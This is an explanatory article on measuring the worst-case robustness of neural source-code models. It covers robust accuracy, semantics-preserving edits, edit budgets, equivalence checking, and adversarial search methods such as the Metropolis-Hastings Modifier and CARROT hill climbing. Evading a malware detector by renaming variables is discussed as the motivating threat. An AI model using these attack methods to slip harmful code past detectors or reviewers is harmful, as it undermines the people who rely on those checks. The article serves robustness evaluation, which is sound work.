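# Measuring the worst-case robustness of neural models of source code

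## What is worst-case robustness for a code model, and why can it not be computed exactly?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. Some code models sort programs by the problem they solve, flag functions that probably contain a defect, or decide whether two fragments are clones, meaning that they do the same job but are written differently. Others predict a variable's type, suggest a function's name, retrieve code that matches a search query, or repair and continue code. Developers usually report a model's accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right.

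Accuracy measures how often a model is right on programs as they were written. Most programs could be written differently and still do the same thing, because programmers choose names freely and can often reorder steps. A semantics-preserving edit changes a program's text but not its behaviour on any valid input. Worst-case robustness is the share of programs for which no such edit, within limits fixed beforehand, makes the model fail.

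The following Java function counts the numbers in an array that lie strictly between two limits.

```java
int countBetween(int[] values, int low, int high) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
        int v = values[i];
        if (v > low && v < high) total++;
    }
    return total;
}
```

One harmless edit renames `total` to `buffer` in all three places. Another swaps the halves of the condition, giving `v < high && v > low`. Their order does not affect the result because neither half changes a stored value. The function returns the same counts in every version, but a code model receives a different sequence of tokens (the words and symbols it splits its input into), so its answer may change.

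Renaming a single variable can change a model's prediction. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) shows two copies of a Java comparison method that differ only in one variable name. The network code2vec, which predicts a method's name from its body, correctly predicts `compareTo` when the variable is called `other`, but predicts `getCount` when it is called `var0`. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), Yefet and colleagues chose arbitrary wrong labels in advance and found variable names that produced them. Their example is a short method that replaces special characters in a text, which code2vec correctly labels `escape`. Renaming its only parameter from `txt` to `claimed` changed the label to `contains`, and renaming it to `expres` changed the label to `done`.

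Names have this much influence because they are informative. On *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, every model tested, including those that had scored best, performed worse when neutral or random identifiers replaced the original ones. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes a tension in which relying on names helps a model when the names are good but makes its answer depend on something that doesn't affect what the program does. Whether a model should ignore names is debatable, since human readers also rely on them and can be misled by them. The argument for using names has some force when the task is to suggest a name, but much less when the task is to detect defects or clones, where the program's behaviour determines the correct answer.

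Researchers measure the worst edit rather than the typical one mainly because of security. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) gives the example of a malware detector. The malware's writer chooses its variable names and needs only one version that evades detection. The paper also notes that code varies in ordinary development, because two programmers, or one programmer on different days, write the same routine differently. An average over typical rewrites may be a more useful measure of robustness to this everyday variation. The average and the worst case are easy to confuse, and several published "robustness" scores are averages.

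### Definitions

Let f be the model, x a program from the test set and y the correct answer for x. The permitted set P(x) contains every version of x that the allowed edits can produce within an edit budget, which is a limit on how much of the program may change, such as "rename at most two variables". The unedited program belongs to P(x) too. Write c(x′) = 1 if f(x′) = y, and c(x′) = 0 if not. Provided that every edit on the list really leaves the correct answer as it was, robustness on the input x is

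R(x) = min { c(x′) : x′ ∈ P(x) }.

The minimum equals 1 only if the model is right on every permitted version, and a single failure anywhere in the set brings it down to 0. Robust accuracy is the average of this quantity over the N inputs of a test set:

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ R(xᵢ).

Average accuracy under edits has a mean where robust accuracy has a minimum:

average accuracy under edits = (1/N) · Σ mean { c(x′) : x′ ∈ P(xᵢ), x′ ≠ xᵢ }.

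Published definitions follow this pattern with small variations that affect how to read the scores. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) studies models that predict the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript programs. Some of the models can abstain, and an input counts as robust if, on every valid modification, the model either gives the correct type or abstains. A model that always abstained would score 100%, so the score should be read alongside the abstention rate. One network reached 99.98% robustness while abstaining on about 70% of inputs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) multiplies the zeros and ones over all variants of a test case, which gives the same result as taking the minimum. However, its variants are different inputs to the same program rather than different versions of the program's text, and the product leaves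 out the original case.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines an image classifier as robust at an image if every image within a distance ε gets the same label. The classifier's pointwise robustness at that image is the smallest ε at which this stops being true, and its adversarial frequency is the probability, over images, that this smallest distance is no larger than a chosen threshold. The same measures can be applied to code by counting edits instead of distance. Pointwise robustness is then the smallest number of edits to a program that changes the model's label, and adversarial frequency is how often that number is within the edit budget. These measures compare the new label with the model's original label, while robust accuracy compares it with the correct one. A defect detector that always answered "no defect" would therefore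 be perfectly robust under the 2016 definition, but its robust accuracy would be only the share of functions that have no defect.

### Ten programs

A small invented test set shows how far the measures can differ. It has ten programs, each with a permitted set containing the unedited text and four edited versions, A to D.

| Program | Unedited | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | right | right |
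| 5 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 7 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model is right on eight of the ten unedited programs, so its accuracy is 80%. It is right on 31 of the 40 edited versions, so its average accuracy under edits is 77.5%, only 2.5 percentage points lower. Its robust accuracy is just 40%, because it is right on every version of only four programs, programs 1 to 4.

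Attack success rate is a further measure, and much of the literature reports it. An attack is an algorithm that searches the permitted set for an adversarial example, meaning a permitted version of a correctly handled program on which the model fails. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the search finds one, and evaluators usually attack only the inputs that the model handled correctly to begin with. An attack that tried all four edits here would start from eight programs and break four of them, a success rate of 50%. When the attack starts from every correctly handled input and misses nothing, the measures fit together:

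robust accuracy = accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

which here gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The formula also explains why a low attack success rate is not worth much by itself. A model that got only two of the ten programs right, and kept both under every edit, would have an attack success rate of 0 and a robust accuracy of 20%, half that of the model in the table.

Scoring the model separately on each kind of edit and taking the lowest accuracy never underestimates robust accuracy, and often overestimates it by a good deal. In the table, accuracy is 70% under edit A and 80% under B, C and D, so this method gives 70%. But different programs fail under different edits, and robust accuracy counts all of those failures because it takes each program's worst result before averaging over programs.

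The gap between average accuracy and robust accuracy widens as the set of permitted versions grows. If each program has 30,000 permitted versions and the model fails on three of them, average accuracy is 99.99% and robust accuracy is zero.

Measurements on real models show the same effect, even with only one edited version per program. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, gave two open language models 40 programs in SystemVerilog, a language for describing and checking hardware. For each of the 295 assignments in these programs, the models had to write an assertion, a formal statement of the condition under which the assignment takes place. A scorer compared the logic of each condition with a reference, so differences in wording did not affect the score. Aditi then replaced all identifiers with neutral ones such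 as `id_000` and ran the models again, always selecting the most probable next token to remove sampling noise.

Under this renaming, the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose from 53.9% to 63.7%, even though the model got 19.5% of the originally correct assignments wrong. It had 159 assignments correct before the renaming and 188 after, with 31 lost and 60 gained. The 128 assignments correct in both versions are 43.4% of the total, which is lower than either accuracy. Across two models and three kinds of edit, the models lost between 9.7% and 27.0% of the originally correct assignments. These rates are rough because the sample has only forty programs, and the assignments within a program depend on one another because a single run of the model produces them all. The direction of the discrepancy does not depend on the sample size, because gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others in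 an average but not in a minimum.

The score in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) has this weakness. The benchmark tests whether language models can work out the types of functions, first with the original names and then after consistent renaming. Its "robustness score" is the accuracy after renaming divided by the accuracy before. The best models tested, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 64.29% and 61.77%. The score is a sensible measure of how much average performance depends on names. But the same ratio applied to the figures from Aditi would give DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 118%, even though the model lost about a fifth of its originally correct answers on that test.

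Bielik and Vechev measured both accuracy and robustness, using a search for the worst edit. Their five network designs, trained in the ordinary way, had accuracies between 82.6% and 89.3% and robustness between 44.9% and 52.4%. The most accurate model had a robustness of 47.4%, while a slightly less accurate one (88.4%) had the highest robustness, 52.4%. Dividing robustness by accuracy implies that the search found edits that made each model fail on roughly 40% to 49% of the inputs it had first handled correctly.

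### The size of the permitted set

The direct way to compute R(x) from its definition is to generate every version in P(x), run the model on each, and take the minimum. Whether this is feasible depends on how many versions there are.

The function `countBetween` has six parameters and local variables: `values`, `low`, `high`, `total`, `i` and `v`. Suppose an evaluator allows 5,000 candidate names, none already used in the function. If all six variables get different new names, there are 5,000 × 4,999 × 4,998 × 4,997 × 4,996 × 4,995 versions, or about 1.6 × 10²². If only one variable may change, there are 6 × 5,000 = 30,000. The table also gives the cases in between, and the time needed to run a model on every version, assuming 1,000 versions per second.

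| Variables renamed | Versions of the function | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 3.7 × 10⁸ | 4 days |
| 3 | about 2.5 × 10¹² | 79 years |
| 6 | about 1.6 × 10²² | 490 billion years |

These times are for one short function. A test set of 1,000 similar functions would take a little over eight hours with one renaming each, and about twelve years with two. Faster hardware would allow at most one more renaming, because each additional renaming multiplies the work by a factor in the thousands. Exact measurement is therefore possible only for very small edit budgets.

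Renaming is the easier case, because a fixed list of names keeps the set of permitted edits finite. Code that has no effect can be inserted without limit, and Bielik and Vechev note that the number of valid changes to a program can be infinite. Their method learns which parts of a program matter for a given prediction and removes connections to the other parts from the model's input. For some inputs, this leaves so little that every valid renaming can be checked. The result holds only for the reduced model on those inputs, and most inputs still cannot be checked exhaustively.

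Without mathematical analysis of the network itself, the versions cannot be sorted into groups that need only one check each, because a result for one renaming implies nothing about another. A compiler discards the names, so for it all 1.6 × 10²² renamings form one group. The model keeps the names, and the measurement has to find out how they affect its answer.

### Gradients and discrete tokens

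Image classifiers have even larger permitted sets, but researchers can find adversarial examples for them quickly using gradients. The gradient gives, for each number in the input, the direction of change that increases the model's error. Because an image is a grid of numbers, researchers can shift every pixel slightly in its own direction and still have an image within the allowed distance. They search for the worst input by repeating these small steps.

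For source code, the climb fails at the first step. A code model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding vector. The gradient is taken with respect to these vectors, but the permitted set consists of tokens. In a simplified model with two numbers per token, `total` might have the vector (0.20, 0.70) and the nearest other name, `sum`, the vector (0.90, 0.10). If increasing the first number raises the error according to the gradient, a step of 0.05 leads to (0.25, 0.70), which is not the vector of any token. Rounding to the nearest token leads back to `total`. Reaching `sum` requires a move of about 0.92, eighteen times the step, and the gradient describes the error only close to the starting point. Real models use far more numbers per token (Bielik and Vechev use 128), so the tokens are scattered through a space that is nearly all empty.

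*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* gives this as one of two reasons why the standard image attacks do not suit code. The other is that every image within a small distance of the original is permissible, and code has no natural counterpart to that distance. The nearest token to a variable name might be a bracket or a keyword, and substituting it would produce code that does not compile. Renaming must also be consistent, so all three occurrences of `total` in the function have to change to the same new name. Two renamings that are harmless separately can also cause a failure in combination.

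Many attacks still use gradients to rank which names to try first, but the evaluator then has to substitute each candidate and run the model to see the effect. An exact answer would be hard to get even if tokens were continuous. Bastani and colleagues write the search for the nearest adversarial image as an exact system of constraints and find that solving it is typically intractable. According to *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, solvers of this type hardly scale to large models that process sequences.

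### Upper and lower bounds

Evaluators can try some of the permitted versions. The search budget limits how many times they may run the model while doing so. It is separate from the edit budget, which limits how much a permitted version may differ from the original program. The result is an estimated robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model handled correctly in every version tried.

One failure on a valid edit proves that R(x) = 0, but a search that finds no failure leaves R(x) undetermined, because a version that was not tried may still fail. In the earlier case of three failures among 30,000 versions, an evaluator who tried 1,000 different versions at random would miss all three about nine times in ten. Estimated robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy on the same test set, and more searching can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The robustness figures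 of Bielik and Vechev are upper bounds of this kind. They come from 1,000 attack iterations with renamings and 300 more with structural changes, numbers chosen to be high enough to bring the bounds close to the true values.

The bound holds only if the edits are valid. An edit that changes what the program does may also change the correct answer, and a model that correctly gives the new answer would then be counted as wrong. Enough such cases can push the estimate below the true value, so it is no longer a bound in either direction.

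A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof, sometimes holding only with a stated probability, that no edit within a given budget changes the model's answer on an input. Where the original answer is correct, a certificate establishes that R(x) = 1. The exhaustive check of 30,000 single renamings is a certificate of the plainest sort if it turns up no failure. Writing certified accuracy for the share of inputs that the model handles correctly and that have a certificate, one gets

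certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ estimated robust accuracy.

Suppose that in the ten-program example an attack finds the failures of programs 5, 6 and 7 but misses program 8's, and someone certifies programs 1 and 2. Estimated robust accuracy is then 50% and certified accuracy is 20%. The true robust accuracy, 40%, lies between them, but neither method alone would give its exact value.

A larger edit budget permits every edit that a smaller one does. A failure found with one renaming therefore still counts when the budget allows two, and a certificate for two renamings also covers one, though it does not establish robustness to three. Robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, so a score has no definite meaning unless its budget is stated.

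The missing lower bound matters most when comparing models. If model A has an estimated robust accuracy of 50% and model B has 60%, B may be more robust, or the attack may have worked less well on B. Both true values could be anywhere below these estimates. A certified accuracy above 50% for B, for the same edits and test set, would prove that B is more robust.

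## Which program edits count, and how is their size bounded?

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same programs and get different robust accuracies because they permit different edits. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that edit programs and compare a model's answers before and after. It found that these studies describe even renaming, one of the most popular edits, inconsistently and in varying detail.

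### Kinds of edit

Most edits in use fall into five kinds. The examples here change `countBetween`, the function from the previous section that counts the array entries strictly between two limits.

Renaming gives a variable, parameter or function a new name everywhere it occurs. Here `v` becomes `var0`.

```java
int var0 = values[i];
if (var0 > low && var0 < high) total++;
```

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built *ReCode*, a benchmark that edits the prompts of models that write Python functions. They rename the most frequent variable to `VAR_0`, to a random string of letters and digits, or to a name suggested by CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. To choose the CodeBERT name, they mask every occurrence of the variable, collect CodeBERT's suggestions and their probabilities at each one, and keep the name with the highest combined score.

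Dead code is code that never runs, or that runs without affecting the result.

```java
int v = values[i];
if (false) { total = low; }
if (v > low && v < high) total++;
```

In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) insert an unused string variable, which developers also leave behind by accident.

Restructuring expresses the same computation with different statements. For example, a `for` loop can become a `while` loop, and an `if` statement that tests two conditions can become two nested `if` statements.

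```java
int i = 0;
while (i < values.length) {
    int v = values[i];
    if (v > low) {
        if (v < high) total++;
    }
    i++;
}
```

Rabin and colleagues also replace `switch` statements with `if` statements, swap two statements that don't depend on each other, and reverse a true/false variable, adjusting every use of it to compensate.

Reformatting changes only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

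```java
if (v > low
        && v < high)
    total++;
```

A Java compiler ignores changes in indentation, but in Python indentation is part of the grammar, so an edit has to keep it consistent. Very small whitespace changes can affect a model's output. In an example from Wang and colleagues, CodeGen-16B-mono completed a function correctly, then got it wrong when the prompt ended with one extra empty line.

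Rewording changes the natural language around the code, such as a comment.

```java
// before: Count the entries between low and high.
// after:  Return how many entries lie between low and high.
```

When a model classifies finished code, changing a comment cannot alter what the program does, even if the new comment is false. But when a model writes code from a description, the description determines which program is correct, so any rewording must keep its meaning. One automatic synonym replacement in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues changes a request to find words in a "string" into a request to find them in a "chain". This loses the technical term, though a programmer might still guess the meaning.

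### Why ordinary distances mislead

For images, evaluators usually limit how much each pixel value may change, and they set the limit low enough that a person sees no difference. Few edits to source code are imperceptible, so a limit on them can't depend on whether a reader would notice the change. Rabin and colleagues avoid the word "robustness" for their own measurements partly because their edits often visibly change a program's appearance.

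Character edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute, but it has little to do with whether an edit is harmless.

| Edit to `countBetween` | Character changes | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `total` to `buffer` in three places | 18 | none |
| Rename `i` to `index` in four places | 16 | none |
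| Change `v < high` to `v > high` | 1 | counts the entries above both limits |
| Change `int i = 0` to `int i = 1` | 1 | skips the first entry |

In a longer function that uses `i` forty times, renaming it to `index` would take 160 character changes, although the programmer makes a single decision. A limit of 20 character changes would forbid that renaming but allow many edits that break the program. Even with a separate check that the program's behaviour is unchanged, the limit would arbitrarily favour short names and rarely used variables.

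Edits rank differently when their size is measured by changes to the syntax tree, the branching structure that a compiler builds from the text. As Rabin and colleagues describe, renaming changes only the labels at the ends of the branches, however often the name occurs, while replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop removes and adds many parts of the tree. Neither measure predicts well how much an edit will disturb a model. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, sorted edits by what they change (code, task description or comment) and by the size of the changed unit. Models were generally most robust to sentence-level changes and significantly vulnerable to changes to single words.

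### Edit budgets

Evaluators instead count edits in units that correspond to a programmer's decisions. They commonly use four kinds of budget, each of which needs further details to define a permitted set.

| Budget | Example | Details to state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edit steps | at most two edits from the list | how much one step may change |
| Number of edit sites | edits at no more than two places | what counts as one place |
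| Number of identifiers changed | at most one renamed variable | which new names are allowed |
| Fixed list of edit types | one edit of each type, applied separately | how strong each edit is, and whether types combine |

How much a budget of steps allows depends on how the evaluator divides the list of edits into steps. Renaming all six variables of `countBetween` takes six steps if the rule renames one variable at a time, but only one if it renames them all at once, as Aditi did with the hardware programs. A step that inserts dead code needs its own length limit, because otherwise a single step could add a thousand lines.

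Counting sites works well for edits with few options. In `countBetween`, an evaluator can swap operands in four places: the three comparisons (`v > low` becomes `low < v`, for instance) and the `&&` that joins two of them. This gives 5 versions, including the original, if at most one place may change, 11 if two may, and 16 if all four may, so checking them all is easy. Renaming, by contrast, offers thousands of options at each site. The evaluator must also decide whether `total` is one site or three, since renaming only one of its three occurrences would break the program.

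A limit on the number of renamed identifiers avoids this difficulty because it counts each variable once, however often it appears. But it is stricter for programs with more names, since two renamings change a third of the names in `countBetween` and only a twentieth in a function with forty. The list of allowed names also matters. Without a limit on length, someone could rename `total` to `thisFunctionHasNoDefect`, which is one identifier but gives a language model a whole sentence to read.

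Evaluators who use a fixed list of edit types usually apply one type at a time, but a model that withstands a renaming and a loop change separately may still fail when both occur together. Asgari and colleagues recommend studying such compound edits and reporting the number of tokens changed. Some lists also set the strength of an edit by probability instead of a firm limit. Wang and colleagues give each character of a task description a 5% chance of a typing error. A description of 100 characters then gets five errors on average, but ten or more in about 3% of draws. In principle every character could get an error, so the worst case over all possible draws would be close to meaningless.

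### Checking that behaviour stays the same

No algorithm can decide, for every program and every edit, whether the edited program is equivalent to the original. Suppose one function immediately returns 0, and another first runs some program Q and then returns 0. The two are equivalent exactly when Q finishes, so an algorithm that decided equivalence for every pair would also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Many pairs are still easy to prove equivalent, and evaluators use rewriting rules, tests or machine-checked proofs instead of a general algorithm.

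A rewriting rule consists of a pattern to replace and conditions under which the replacement is safe. Rabin and colleagues, for example, exchange two statements only if neither affects the other's data or determines whether it runs. Most evaluators rely on rules because they are fast and work on any amount of code. The risk lies in conditions that the rule's designer overlooked. The rewriting of `for` as `while` above moves `i++` to the end of the loop body, which goes wrong here:

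```java
for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
    if (values[i] < 0) continue;
    total += values[i];
}
```

In the `for` loop, `continue` goes to `i++`, but in the rewritten loop it skips `i++`, so the program never gets past the first negative entry. Swapping the halves of a condition can also break a program. Java checks `values.length > 0 && values[0] > low` from left to right and stops if the array is empty. With the halves swapped, it reads `values[0]` first and crashes on an empty array. Whether inserted dead code compiles depends on the language. Java accepts `if (false) { ... }` but rejects `while (false) { ... }` as unreachable. Liu and colleagues point out that even renaming can introduce errors if it misses an occurrence of the name.

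Tests catch many of these mistakes. The evaluator runs the original and the edited program on the same inputs and discards the edit if the results differ. A single array with a negative entry would expose the endless loop. But if a faulty edit turned `v < high` into `v <= high`, the tests would catch it only if some array contained an entry equal to `high`. Tests also require code that runs, but datasets for defect detection often consist of single functions taken from large projects.

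A proof can show that an edit preserves a program's output on every input. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) applied five kinds of edit to 185 tasks from VERINA, a benchmark of Lean programs with formal specifications. Lean is a proof assistant in which people write both programs and formal proofs, and it checks each step of a proof mechanically. Mandiga and Li kept an edited version C′ of a program C only if Lean accepted a proof that C(x) = C′(x) for every input x.

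| Edit | Candidates | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Store the result in a temporary variable before returning it | 181 | 180 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 179 | 178 |
| Exchange the operands of an operation such as addition | 122 | 50 |
| Negate a condition and exchange its two branches | 32 | 32 |
| Move the `else` branch into a helper function | 18 | 18 |

In total, 458 of 532 candidates passed. Lean proved 378 of them by doing little more than unfolding definitions, so most of the proofs concern edits whose equivalence is nearly obvious. The result for exchanged operands was weak because Mandiga and Li searched for proofs with a fixed sequence of automatic techniques. Of the exchanges that failed, 98.6% were in recursive functions, and proving those equivalent often takes an induction that the search could not construct. A failed search therefore doesn't show that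 an edit changes the program's behavior.

The experiment measured whether existing correctness proofs still held after each edit, but did not test how code models respond to the edited programs. The equivalence proofs differ from the robustness certificates in the previous section because they concern two programs, not a model's answer. The approach would take more work for Java or Python, where a proof has to account for crashes and changes to stored data as well as a function's return value.

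An edit has to preserve the correct answer, and preserving the program's behaviour is a proxy for that. Changing the number 3 to 7 changes what a program computes, but a variable holding that number is still an integer, so Bielik and Vechev could allow such changes when testing type prediction. In defect detection, an edit that preserves behaviour may still change the correct answer, because some reviewers would count an inserted line that never runs as a flaw.

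### What an invalid edit does to the score

If invalid edits are included, estimated robust accuracy is no longer an upper bound, because the evaluator may count a correct change of answer as a failure. For example, a defect detector would be right to flag the swapped array condition above.

In the ten-program example, program 8 failed only on version D. If D had introduced a real defect and the model had correctly detected it, program 8 should count as robust. True robust accuracy would then be 50%, but the evaluator would still report 40%.

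Worst-case measurement is far more sensitive to such errors than an average. Suppose that 1% of edited versions are invalid, that these are spread at random, and that a perfectly robust model gives the new correct answer on each of them, which is scored as wrong. Its average accuracy under edits would be 99%. If the evaluator tried 100 versions of every program, about 63% of programs would have at least one invalid version, and estimated robust accuracy would be about 37%. A guided search could lower the estimate further, because it looks for versions on which the model's answer changes, and an invalid edit is likely to change it.

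An evaluator who wants a trustworthy upper bound on robustness should leave out doubtful edits, because a single invalid edit can push the estimate below the true value. If some of the excluded edits turn out to be valid, the estimate can only be higher or unchanged, so it is still an upper bound on robustness to the full set of valid edits. The bound may be looser, though, and possibly unrepresentative. For example, keeping only edits with a Lean proof would have removed most exchanged operands in recursive functions.

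The only direct way to check whether an edit to a task description preserves its meaning is to ask people. Wang and colleagues showed five annotators 150 pairs of original and edited prompts from MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python tasks. The annotators rated each pair 1 if the edit preserved the meaning exactly, 0.5 if it changed the meaning slightly, and 0 if it changed the meaning completely. The average rating was 0.92, and 90% of the pairs received a 1 from a majority of the annotators.

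However, the benchmark counts a prompt as handled only if the model succeeds on all of its randomly edited versions, usually five for each type of edit. If each version independently had a one in ten chance of changing the task, about 41% of prompts would have at least one such version among five. This estimate is pessimistic, because the same program is often still correct after a slight change in the prompt's meaning. Still, some of the recorded failures may be due to the edit rather than the model.

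### Naturalness

An edit can preserve a program's behaviour and still produce code that nobody would write. Such an edit is valid, and a failure on it is a real failure, but whether to permit it depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Restricting the permitted set to natural edits shrinks it, so robust accuracy can only rise or stay the same. Scores for natural edits are therefore not comparable with scores for all valid edits.

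Wang and colleagues also had five annotators rate naturalness as 1 (natural), 0.5 (possible but rare) or 0 (not natural). Unedited prompts scored 0.92, and edited ones scored 0.75 for HumanEval and 0.80 for MBPP. Most of the drop came from edits that imitate typing errors, such as swapped letters and random capitals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the annotators' agreement on edited prompts was only 0.36 for naturalness, compared with 0.52 for meaning. Programmers evidently differ about what natural code looks like, so small differences in naturalness scores mean little.

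Another possible standard is frequency in real code, which does not always match intuition. Rabin and colleagues found more than 75,000 Java classes on GitHub that used the name `var0`, even though it looks artificial.

The case for natural edits is strongest when the question is everyday reliability. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) cites a finding by Tao and colleagues that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected because of bad names or broken coding conventions. Code with strange names may therefore never enter a well-run project, and a model's failure on it would rarely affect anyone there. Natural rewrites are also the right test for task descriptions, which mostly come from users who want a correct program. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the prompts, but such an attacker would not need to preserve the prompts' meaning.

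A malware author has to get a program past the detector but not past a code reviewer. Leaving out unnatural edits would exclude the versions this attacker would use, and the robustness score would be too high. An attacker who tries to slip harmful code into an open-source project has to get it past both an automatic detector and a human reviewer. Naturalness therefore limits which edits this attacker can use, and how strict the limit should be depends on how carefully the project's reviewers read.

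## How does a search for failing edits estimate the worst case?

After deciding which edits to permit, an evaluator searches for the ones that make the model fail. Most attacks use the model's output on the versions of the code already tried to choose the next one. The better an attack chooses, the closer its estimate comes to the true worst case.

### The toolkit estimator

CARROT, the framework described in *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, combines the results of several attacks in one score. For a toolkit of attacks, each input x scores

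m(x) = 0 if any attack in the toolkit finds a version of x on which the model fails, and m(x) = 1 otherwise.

The estimate is the average of these scores over the N test inputs, (1/N) · Σ m(xᵢ). If inputs that the model gets wrong before any edit also score 0, this average is the estimated robust accuracy defined earlier. Otherwise the evaluator has to multiply the average by the model's accuracy to get the estimated robust accuracy.

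V(x) is the set containing the unedited program and every version that the attacks try. m(x) is the minimum of c over V(x), while R(x) is the minimum over all of P(x). If every edit is valid and within the budget, V(x) is a subset of P(x), so m(x) ≥ R(x) and the average of m is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Running another attack adds versions to V(x), which can change m(x) from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1.

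In the ten-program example, suppose one attack finds the failures of programs 5 and 6, and another finds those of programs 6 and 7. Each attack alone gives an estimate of 60%. The toolkit gives 50% because each attack finds a failure that the other misses. A third attack that finds only program 8's failure would lower the estimate to the true value of 40%, even though it has the lowest success rate of the three.

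Adding attacks to the toolkit is guaranteed never to raise the estimate only if the earlier attacks run exactly as before. If the evaluator divides a fixed number of model runs among more attacks, each attack gets fewer runs and may miss failures it would have found with more. Many attacks are also partly random, so repeating one can miss failures it found the first time. The evaluator can avoid losing known failures by storing every failing version and testing it again in later evaluations of the same model.

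### Random renaming and the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier

The simplest attack picks a variable and a new name at random, runs the model on the renamed program, and repeats until the model fails or the search budget runs out. Unsuccessful attempts don't guide later ones. If the model fails on three of 30,000 permitted versions, an evaluator needs about 30,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding one of the three, which is about as many model runs as checking every version once.

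*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) turned random renaming into a guided search called the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM). MHM is named after a statistical method that samples from a distribution by proposing random moves from one candidate to the next and accepting only some of them. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label for the current version of the program. Each iteration of MHM works as follows.

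1. Choose one of the identifiers defined in the program, all with equal probability.
2. Choose a new name from a list of candidates that the program does not already use, again with equal probability.
3. Rename the identifier everywhere, run the model, and record the new probability p′ of the correct label.
4. Accept the renaming with probability min{1, (1 − p′)/(1 − p)}. If the attack rejects it, keep the previous version.

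The published algorithm runs until it has found the requested number of adversarial examples or reached its iteration limit, but one example is enough to estimate robustness.

The ratio in step 4 is the total probability of all wrong labels, 1 − p, after the renaming divided by its value before. If p falls from 0.90 to 0.84, the ratio is 0.16/0.10 = 1.6, and MHM always accepts the renaming. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the ratio is 0.08/0.10, so MHM still accepts 80% of the time. Even a larger rise, from 0.60 to 0.70, has a 75% chance of acceptance. MHM therefore tends to move towards failing versions, but it also accepts some renamings that move away from them.

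Zhang and colleagues note that the walk eventually converges, meaning that over a very long run it visits each version in proportion to 1 − p. It then visits each failing version more often than each harmless one, but it can still spend few of its steps on failing versions if the harmless ones are far more numerous. Suppose that, among the 30,000 versions, the model gives the wrong labels a total probability of 0.6 on each of the three failing versions and 0.05 on each of the others. In the long run, the walk would spend 1.8/(1.8 + 1,499.85) of its steps, or about 0.12%, on failing versions. That is twelve times the rate of uniform random choice, but still only about one step in 830.

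Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on Open Judge, a dataset of 52,000 C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems, where the model has to identify which problem a program solves. Before the attack, an LSTM, which reads the program as a sequence of tokens, had an accuracy of 92.9%, and ASTNN, which reads its syntax tree, had an accuracy of 98.2%. MHM found adversarial examples for 71.3% of the attacked programs with the LSTM and 92.1% with ASTNN. If the attacked programs were typical of the test set, the estimated robust accuracy is lower for ASTNN (about 8%) than for the LSTM (about 27%), although ASTNN was more accurate before the attack.

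GeneticAttack, a method designed for ordinary text that replaces individual words, changed the LSTM's answer on 92.5% of the programs. Only 11.1% of the resulting programs were valid, so its real success rate was 10.3%. Counting only valid programs puts the LSTM's estimated robust accuracy at about 83%, compared with about 7% if every changed answer is counted. MHM produced a much lower valid estimate because all of its renamings followed the rules of the language.

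MHM ignores meaning when it chooses names, so its renamings can look odd. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* gives an example where MHM fools a model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while the paper's own attack, ALERT, succeeds on the same code with `queue`. Both renamings are valid, but a human reviewer would be more likely to question the first.

### Hill climbing in CARROT

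CARROT's attacks use hill climbing to increase the model's error. In each iteration, the attack generates several edited versions of the current program, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. The next iteration starts from that version.

In this example, a classifier reads the function `countBetween` without its name and labels it "counting" or "searching". The evaluator allows at most two renamed variables and tests three candidates per iteration. All the probabilities are invented.

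| Iteration | Candidate | Probability of "counting" | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unedited function | 0.90 | |
| 1 | `total` becomes `buffer` | 0.84 | no |
| 1 | `total` becomes `index` | 0.88 | no |
| 1 | `total` becomes `found` | 0.71 | yes |
| 2 | `found` stays, `v` becomes `tmp` | 0.73 | no |
| 2 | `found` stays, `v` becomes `item` | 0.66 | no |
| 2 | `found` stays, `v` becomes `key` | 0.46 | yes |

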